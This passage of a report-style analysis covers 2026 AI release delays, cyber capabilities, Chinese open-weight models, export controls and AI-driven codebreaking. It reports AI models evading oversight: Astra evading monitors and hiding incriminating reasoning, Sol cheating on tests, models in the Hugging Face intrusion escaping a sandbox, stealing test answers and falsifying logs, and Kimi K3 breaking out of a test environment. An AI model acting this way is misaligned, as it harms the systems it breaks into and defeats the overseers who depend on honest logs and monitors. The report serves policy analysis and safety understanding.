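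OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. Accounts that look risky get stricter rules. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI moved hacking-related work into isolated environments and extended its automated monitoring, which checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. The company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

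OpenAI also tested for the behaviour that had caused the July incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, so that a model could cheat by attacking them instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for these targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and a model that passes it may still misbehave in different situations.

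The case is weaker on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors partly rely on. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to, though OpenAI stressed that its evidence came largely from tests of this kind. The delay therefore gave OpenAI time to extend a safeguard that works less well on Astra, the model that prompted the extension.

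Astra's general release left out its strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers got those first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Approved defenders gained only a few days' lead on the model as a whole, but a longer, open-ended lead on the functions that matter most for hardening systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might flag other users' legitimate work, and that a flagged task would stop altogether for developers who connect their own software to the model.

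Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's measures in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to slow frontier AI development and announced steps that Anthropic had already taken. The essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

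Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

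The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Models already on sale remained available. As in April and June, Anthropic did not say how many repairs others should finish first.

Its third step was an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though research on safety, alignment and security can go ahead. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

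Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It also points out that the delay was already known, because Anthropic had told prospective investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a model by more than a month. The article concedes that this disclosure is the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. There is less assurance about the 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and, as Tech Trenches notes, Amodei names nobody who will check that staff observe the wait.

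### Why six weeks may amount to three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Using its model, the group estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that pretraining is delayed.

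The estimate is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have. A training run that starts in January can presumably use what they learn and so make up most of the lost time.

The group thinks the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence.

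| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
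| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all office work | About 3.5–5 months |

A wait can postpone a distant milestone by more than its own length, probably because it recurs with each new model and delays later ones. The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. All the figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland considers the longer-wait estimates highly uncertain.

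The estimate of two to three days also measures only when a capability first exists. It leaves out the main purpose of Anthropic's delay, which is to make the model's weights harder to steal. A state that stole them would have the capability at once, even if its own developers were months behind. If six weeks of security work prevented one such theft, it would protect a head start much longer than three days. The estimate also leaves out the hold on general release, which keeps a finished model away from casual attackers without slowing research.

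### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI probably lost little by waiting with GPT-5.6. Its closest rival, Anthropic, could not sell its own best model, Fable 5, until 1 July, five days into the 13-day delay. Anthropic then had eight days of sales before GPT-5.6 became public. The government had restrained both companies at nearly the same time, and according to the two-developer table, that is when a developer loses least by waiting.

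In August OpenAI waited while its rivals kept selling their models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the time Astra launched Anthropic had Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the market, and Google had Gemini 3.8 Flash. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals and open-weight developers in its pace of releases. But Astra arrived with what OpenAI described as the best results yet in coding, science and computer use, so OpenAI seems to have lost some weeks of sales but kept its place at the front. Futurum Group also notes that all three companies now keep their most cyber-capable versions behind separate access tiers. A rival therefore could not take OpenAI's security customers simply by selling openly what OpenAI held back.

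OpenAI also had a reason to wait that is missing from the race models, where the harm is shared. Its own models had just broken into another company, and a second break-in would have hurt OpenAI in particular, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials, while its competitors carried on. This is close to the private liability that Tan proposes as a remedy, and it may explain why OpenAI waited alone when the simple model predicts it would not.

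Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has claimed a larger loss from an earlier delay. In an October statement on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, he said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That period began before the April announcement, so it is longer than the 63 days during which outsiders knew of the model but could not buy it. Amodei has an interest in making the loss look large, but his claim fits the record, since OpenAI was offering a comparable model to vetted defenders by May.

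It is too early to know what the November delay will cost. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell while the next one was delayed. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence but gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Neither company's move amounts to a matching pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

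Amodei argues that restraint can also benefit a company. Some recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the concession matters more than Amodei allows, because a company that races to lead on safety also pushes others to race on capability. thezvi adds that the company could set an example from second place.

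Longer delays to American releases would not necessarily help Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They train on the answers of American models, copy proven methods and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese developers would have less recent work to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same or even widen. This argument applies best to release delays like GPT-5.6's, though that delay, at 13 days, was too short to matter much either way.

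Anthropic's postponed training run is different, because the models that Chinese developers learn from are already on sale. If the six-week delay came straight off a lead of six to seven months, Anthropic would lose about a fifth of that lead. If Lifland's estimate is right, it would lose only a few days, because research continues during the delay. For the same reason, the delay would do little to slow AI progress.

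## Chinese open-weight models and other governments

The US government can delay the release of an American model, but it cannot delay releases by Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, Chinese developers of strong open-weight models. An American delay is useful only until one of these companies publishes an equivalent model, so how long it stays useful depends on how far behind they are and when they choose to publish.

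### How the UK measured the gap

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, then counted the months between the release of each open model and that of closed models with similar scores. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 separate tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does, and on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone like a data analyst, while the eight hardest normally require ten years' experience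 in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
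| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability on par with Opus 4.6. CAISI found its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

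The open models were also much cheaper to run. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved.

### Why an attacker's catch-up time is different

AISI measured the time from one release to another. The catch-up time in Commey's model can be shorter, because an adversary who steals a model or buys access to it does not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. A Chinese agency might also use a Chinese developer's model before the public can. AISI adds that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, though a determined attacker would.

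Other differences suggest a longer wait. The simulated networks have no security staff watching them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that gets halfway through such a network may make no progress against a well-run bank's.

The biggest problem with AISI's estimate of the lag is that all the closed models in the comparison came out by February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A government deciding on a delay needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind the model it wants to withhold, but AISI's estimate only covers older models.

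Four to seven months is still a better guess than most. The head start that did best in Landolt and colleagues' model was 168 days, or about five and a half months, which falls within that range.

### Kimi K3 and its eleven days

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.7 trillion parameters. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service and planned to release the weights later.

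British and American testers published a preliminary assessment of K3 on 23 July. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 thus closed about a third of the gap in steps a month after GLM-5.2 came out, but less than a third of the gap in difficulty, because the later steps are harder. The assessment also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to Forkast. At some point K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to enter other companies' systems.

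Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after the unveiling and four days after the assessment. Neither government had the power to stop it. Defenders had eleven days of hosted access before the release, less time than maintainers took on average to write a fix for one serious flaw.

A US model may have contributed to K3's strength. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about eighteen days before K3 appeared, with the June recall in between. Its filters had kept risky security requests away from it, so a model trained on its answers would have gained general skill but little training in writing exploits. That fits K3's results, but so would Moonshot putting less effort into hacking ability, so the test scores are weak evidence for the accusation.

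### What Chinese developers hold back

Moonshot changed its approach with its next large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

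The share of the test that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model's score of 81% was still far above the 33% that The Next Web reports for Moonshot's previous model. One would expect this if hacking ability comes largely from general skill with code, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview, because removing the obvious material would then take away only part of that ability.

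Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. AISI notes that anyone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out means finding the material and paying for further training, which would put off a casual attacker more than a state. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called the method a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

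Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limits how strong a model's cyber capabilities may be, but not when Moonshot may publish it. Whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a stronger one too. The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, again less than two weeks after the announcement, so defenders got no more time than before.

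Z.ai came closer to offering a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had trained it to do this by having it practise in controlled environments. The company gave selected security partners access first and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, but lasted 14 days rather than 63.

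Other companies made similar moves in the autumn, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba's decision has an obvious commercial explanation, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone for access.

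Moonshot and Z.ai are harder to explain that way, because they gave something up while rivals were close. Moonshot accepted a lower score and published anyway, and Z.ai waited although Moonshot had published K3 less than three weeks earlier. Both companies showed restraint under competition, but they gave up little. A two-week wait loses a developer few customers, and most people who download a model for office work or programming will not miss the hacking skills.

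Fear of new rules may also have influenced Moonshot's choice of training data. The company must have made that choice before the Chinese government published its draft export controls in mid-October, because it has to choose the data before it trains a model. But officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year, so Moonshot may have known the controls were coming.

### What Chinese officials review

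On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted exports. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, if it passes set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence above certain thresholds.

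Separate rules cover large models of any kind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passes any of these marks:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

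By 20 October, the largest training runs behind released Chinese models had used about a fifth of the first amount. Only four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the rule concerns models trained on "important data", a term that China's internet regulator defines broadly.

The licences are only a proposal, but since 16 October companies have had to register such exports with the commerce ministry. This form of state review has been quick. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for publishing their models abroad. MiniMax said its registration covered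 some models it had not yet released, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The registration form covers what an export office needs to know (the recipient, the user, the intended use and the level of secrecy), but not how well a model can hack or whether anyone has had time to repair their systems.

The draft also leaves large gaps. It exempts technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk points out that a company gains by publishing a large model before the rules become final. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, eleven days before the public comment period closed, though it may have planned that date anyway. Open-source exports would get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences, and foreigners could still use even a restricted model through its developer's online service.

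ChinaTalk sees the rules on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and the rules on cyber capabilities as a way to protect the state. Both motives could lead Beijing to keep the weights of its strongest models in China. That would help Washington, because criminals outside China would wait longer for an open-weight equivalent of a withheld American model. It would not slow Chinese agencies, which could still use the models.

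### Attacks with open and resold models

Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models.

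The NCSC judged that the attacks used known methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The models' low cost probably matters more than their skill, because an attacker who can try a known method on a thousand small firms for a few hundred dollars does not need a model that writes new exploits.

The rise in attacks began shortly after the weights of K3 and GLM-5.3 became public, but timing alone doesn't show that attackers used either model. If the NCSC is right about the attackers' methods, a longer delay for the strongest American models would have prevented few of these attacks. The victims needed to install existing patches and protect their passwords. Resold access is a separate problem, and developers can reduce it by checking who their customers are.

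### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models carried out one of the year's most serious intrusions, the July break-in at Hugging Face, during a hacking test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of the company's servers to run code. The models then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion.

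The investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. Commercial models' filters failed to distinguish the investigators from attackers, so they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose models had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse so that it could measure their full hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages for them. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and took those answers from its live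 database. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release the prototype, which it has since shut down and encrypted. Delaying release would therefore not have contained it. Delay may even increase this kind of risk if a developer keeps testing a strong model internally with its safeguards off, because the public then depends on the developer's own containment, which failed here. The June executive order might not have helped either, since its reviews come before a release and none was planned for this model.

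The incident also shows how restricted access can hurt defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company has a commercial interest in open models, but the refusals did happen. Hugging Face's disclosure was more cautious, saying the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running a model takes hardware and skilled staff, which a hospital or a small town's water company may not have.

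### Governments that depend on American models

Foreign defenders had a different reason to want a model of their own. Britain had unusually good access to American models, since AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch. Most other countries did not get access until the June expansion of Project Glasswing, and the recall interrupted it ten days later. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, so a foreign electricity company could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still lost access because of its location.

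After the recall, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders about this dependence. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the lack of global rules on AI posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Other governments have been affected without being customers. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals.

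A government that wants independence can try to build its own frontier model, but this is very expensive. Chinese developers, despite their large domestic industry, had not released a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by late October, so a medium-sized country is unlikely to do better soon.

Downloading an open-weight model is far cheaper. AISI notes that such a model gives its users a dependable base because its provider cannot change or withdraw it. If Canada's tax agency had used GLM-5.2 to search its own code for flaws, neither Washington nor Beijing could have cut off its access with a letter. The agency would have been working several months behind the frontier, but Anthropic itself says that widely available models can already find large numbers of flaws. For most of the work governments do to secure their own systems, reliable access may matter more than having the best model.

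However, the strongest models of this kind were Chinese, so the government would be replacing one dependence with another. It could keep the version it had, but the next one might need a licence from China's commerce ministry. Chinese state media have noticed the opportunity. Six days after China proposed export controls of its own, the account that announced the registrations accused the United States of using export bans and technology blockades to protect its dominance, and said that China was not following this path.

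### What the US–China talks have produced

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could in principle sustain a delay, because neither would fall behind the other by waiting. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026 but have announced nothing about when companies may release or publish a model.

The September summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that one aim of the dialogue was to share best practices for testing advanced models. This aim is the closest the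 talks have come to the question of release, since two governments that trusted each other's tests could at least agree on which models were dangerous.

On 19 November Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

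Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each country would need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission, as OpenAI's models did in July.

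Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept a joint delay that would preserve the other's lead. The US government also says it will not let anyone slow it down.

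## The NSA and AI research on codebreaking

In the autumn of 2026, at about the time President Trump was telling foreign leaders that he opposed global rules on AI, his administration was privately asking American developers to stop some research. According to press reports, the NSA, which protects sensitive US government systems and also breaks foreign codes, wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to pause work on attacking encryption. Earlier interventions that year had kept finished models from customers, while this one concerned knowledge that the developers had not sold. A delay would give governments and companies more time to replace the encryption that the research had weakened.

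### The encryption at risk

Two computers that have never been in contact must agree on a shared key before they can encrypt messages to each other, even though strangers may be listening. They do this with arithmetic that is easy to perform but hard to reverse.

Suppose a browser and a bank both start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The bank does the same with its own secret number, 7, and sends 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power of 3, the bank raises 10 to the power of 7, and both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, and must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10. That takes three tries here, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer finish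 in a useful time.

Many websites use a version of this exchange based on elliptic curves, such as the standard curve P-256. An older system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* explains that both also support digital signatures, which prove that a payment or software update came from its supposed sender.

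A large enough quantum computer could undo both kinds of arithmetic. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematics, which should resist quantum computers too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed three such standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

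### From publication to secrecy

Anthropic openly published its first results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One applies to a shortened version of AES, the most common method of encrypting data once both sides have a key. The other applies to HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers hoped NIST would adopt as a post-quantum standard. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

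Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so nobody had any equipment to replace. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after the attack appeared, made a similar point. He thought there was no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new encryption and could gain confidence in whichever schemes survived.

Other results stayed private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the administration and the developers had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

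On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to a summary of the article, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

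By then rumours had been circulating for more than a week, and some mixed up two discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which it had shared privately with several cryptographers that month. The main result is a method for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than anyone had thought possible, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is slower than existing attacks. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praised the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside experts, for establishing that the papers broke no standard in use.

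The private findings affect encryption that people use now. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's NCSC, saying that they were different from the theoretical threat in Anthropic's papers. The private findings about the old encryption are therefore a more immediate concern than the published doubts about the new encryption.

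On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems, the networks that handle classified information, intelligence and military command, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The same day the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA said jointly that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. That evening eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two developers, endorsed the call to migrate.

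### What each side has said

The fullest on-the-record account is the joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic issued on 5 December. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

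| | Officials, on the record | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unnamed sources in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers found | Discoveries that affect some encryption now in use | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Progress that could plausibly break encryption, given enough computing power |
| How urgent it is | No immediate and widespread threat, but migrate faster | No immediate threat to the public, but migrate faster | The findings alarmed the NSA |
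| Whether research stopped | No confirmation or denial by 4 December | No mention of a pause | The government asked for one, and it is unclear whether every company complied |

The statement defends testing models for codebreaking ability before release as good practice. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the companies were apparently still running such tests. That is a fair reading, and it is consistent with the press reports, because a company could halt most of its research and keep a small team testing new models, which is roughly what the NSA reportedly asked for. There is no on-the-record confirmation of whether either company stopped any of its research.

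Nobody has publicly named the weakened encryption either. RSA and elliptic curves are the obvious candidates, since the companies say that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, an elliptic curve. This suggests that elliptic curves were weakened, though both firms would eventually have had to leave P-256 because of quantum computers.

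Outsiders can't check the December findings. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A partial speed-up is harder to confirm because, even if a computer checks the proof, an expert still has to judge whether the theorem describes the real encryption. The best public evidence that the findings are real is Whitehouse's statement to the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", as reported in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

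### Why changing encryption is slow

A software flaw's maintainer can fix it with one patch, but encryption is built into browsers, servers, payment terminals, satellites and door locks, and an organisation has to find every place it uses the old kind before it can replace it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency asked operators, among other steps, to make an inventory of everything that depends on the old algorithms.

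The easiest part is key agreement between a browser and a website, which needs only a software update at each end. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, could already protect 73% of the human traffic reaching its network this way, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Whitehouse put the figure for Britain at about 70%. Small firms with modern devices and automatic updates may only have to wait for their suppliers to finish.

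Devices that check signatures in hardware are the hardest to fix. For example, a controller that opens and closes valves at a water utility may have its manufacturer's key stored permanently in a chip, and install new software only if that key confirms the manufacturer's signature. If someone learns to forge the signature, the controller will accept malicious software as genuine. The manufacturer cannot fix this with an update, because the old algorithm is part of the chip. The utility has to replace the controller, and may have thousands of them.

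The NSA warned that buying such equipment now without post-quantum protection would create weaknesses that last for the life of the device. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency wants operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix at once. New equipment also needs spare memory and processing power so that its owners can change algorithms again if someone weakens the new ones.

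### Reading old messages later

Replacing encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. In the example above, an eavesdropper who can't solve the puzzle today can store the numbers 10 and 17 with the scrambled conversation. If someone finds a way to solve it in 2032, the eavesdropper can recover the key, 14, and read the conversation from 2026. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". It warned of the danger in August 2023 in a joint notice with two other agencies.

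Long-lived secrets therefore need protection well before the old encryption fails. If a foreign ministry changes its systems on the last day of 2030, a cable it sent the day before is still protected only by the old encryption, which has to hold until the end of 2040 if the cable must stay secret for ten years. Signatures, by contrast, become unsafe only once forgery is possible, because a forger can't go back and slip a false update into a machine in 2026. But the hardware that checks signatures takes the longest to replace.

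This gives secrecy a benefit for codebreaking methods that it lacks for software flaws. Hiding a flaw in a file-compression library achieves little unless somebody repairs the library in the meantime, but hiding a codebreaking method helps even if nobody repairs anything, because stolen messages lose value as they age. Information about troop movements in 2026 will matter little in 2036, though the names of spies will probably still matter.

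### Deadlines and progress

Most of the official deadlines were set before the December warning. On 23 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the move to post-quantum cryptography, separate from the June order on frontier models. The cryptography order brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. In *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House's budget office then told civilian agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The military dates below come from the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy*, and those for other national security systems come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

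| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of equipment for US national security systems | New equipment supports post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
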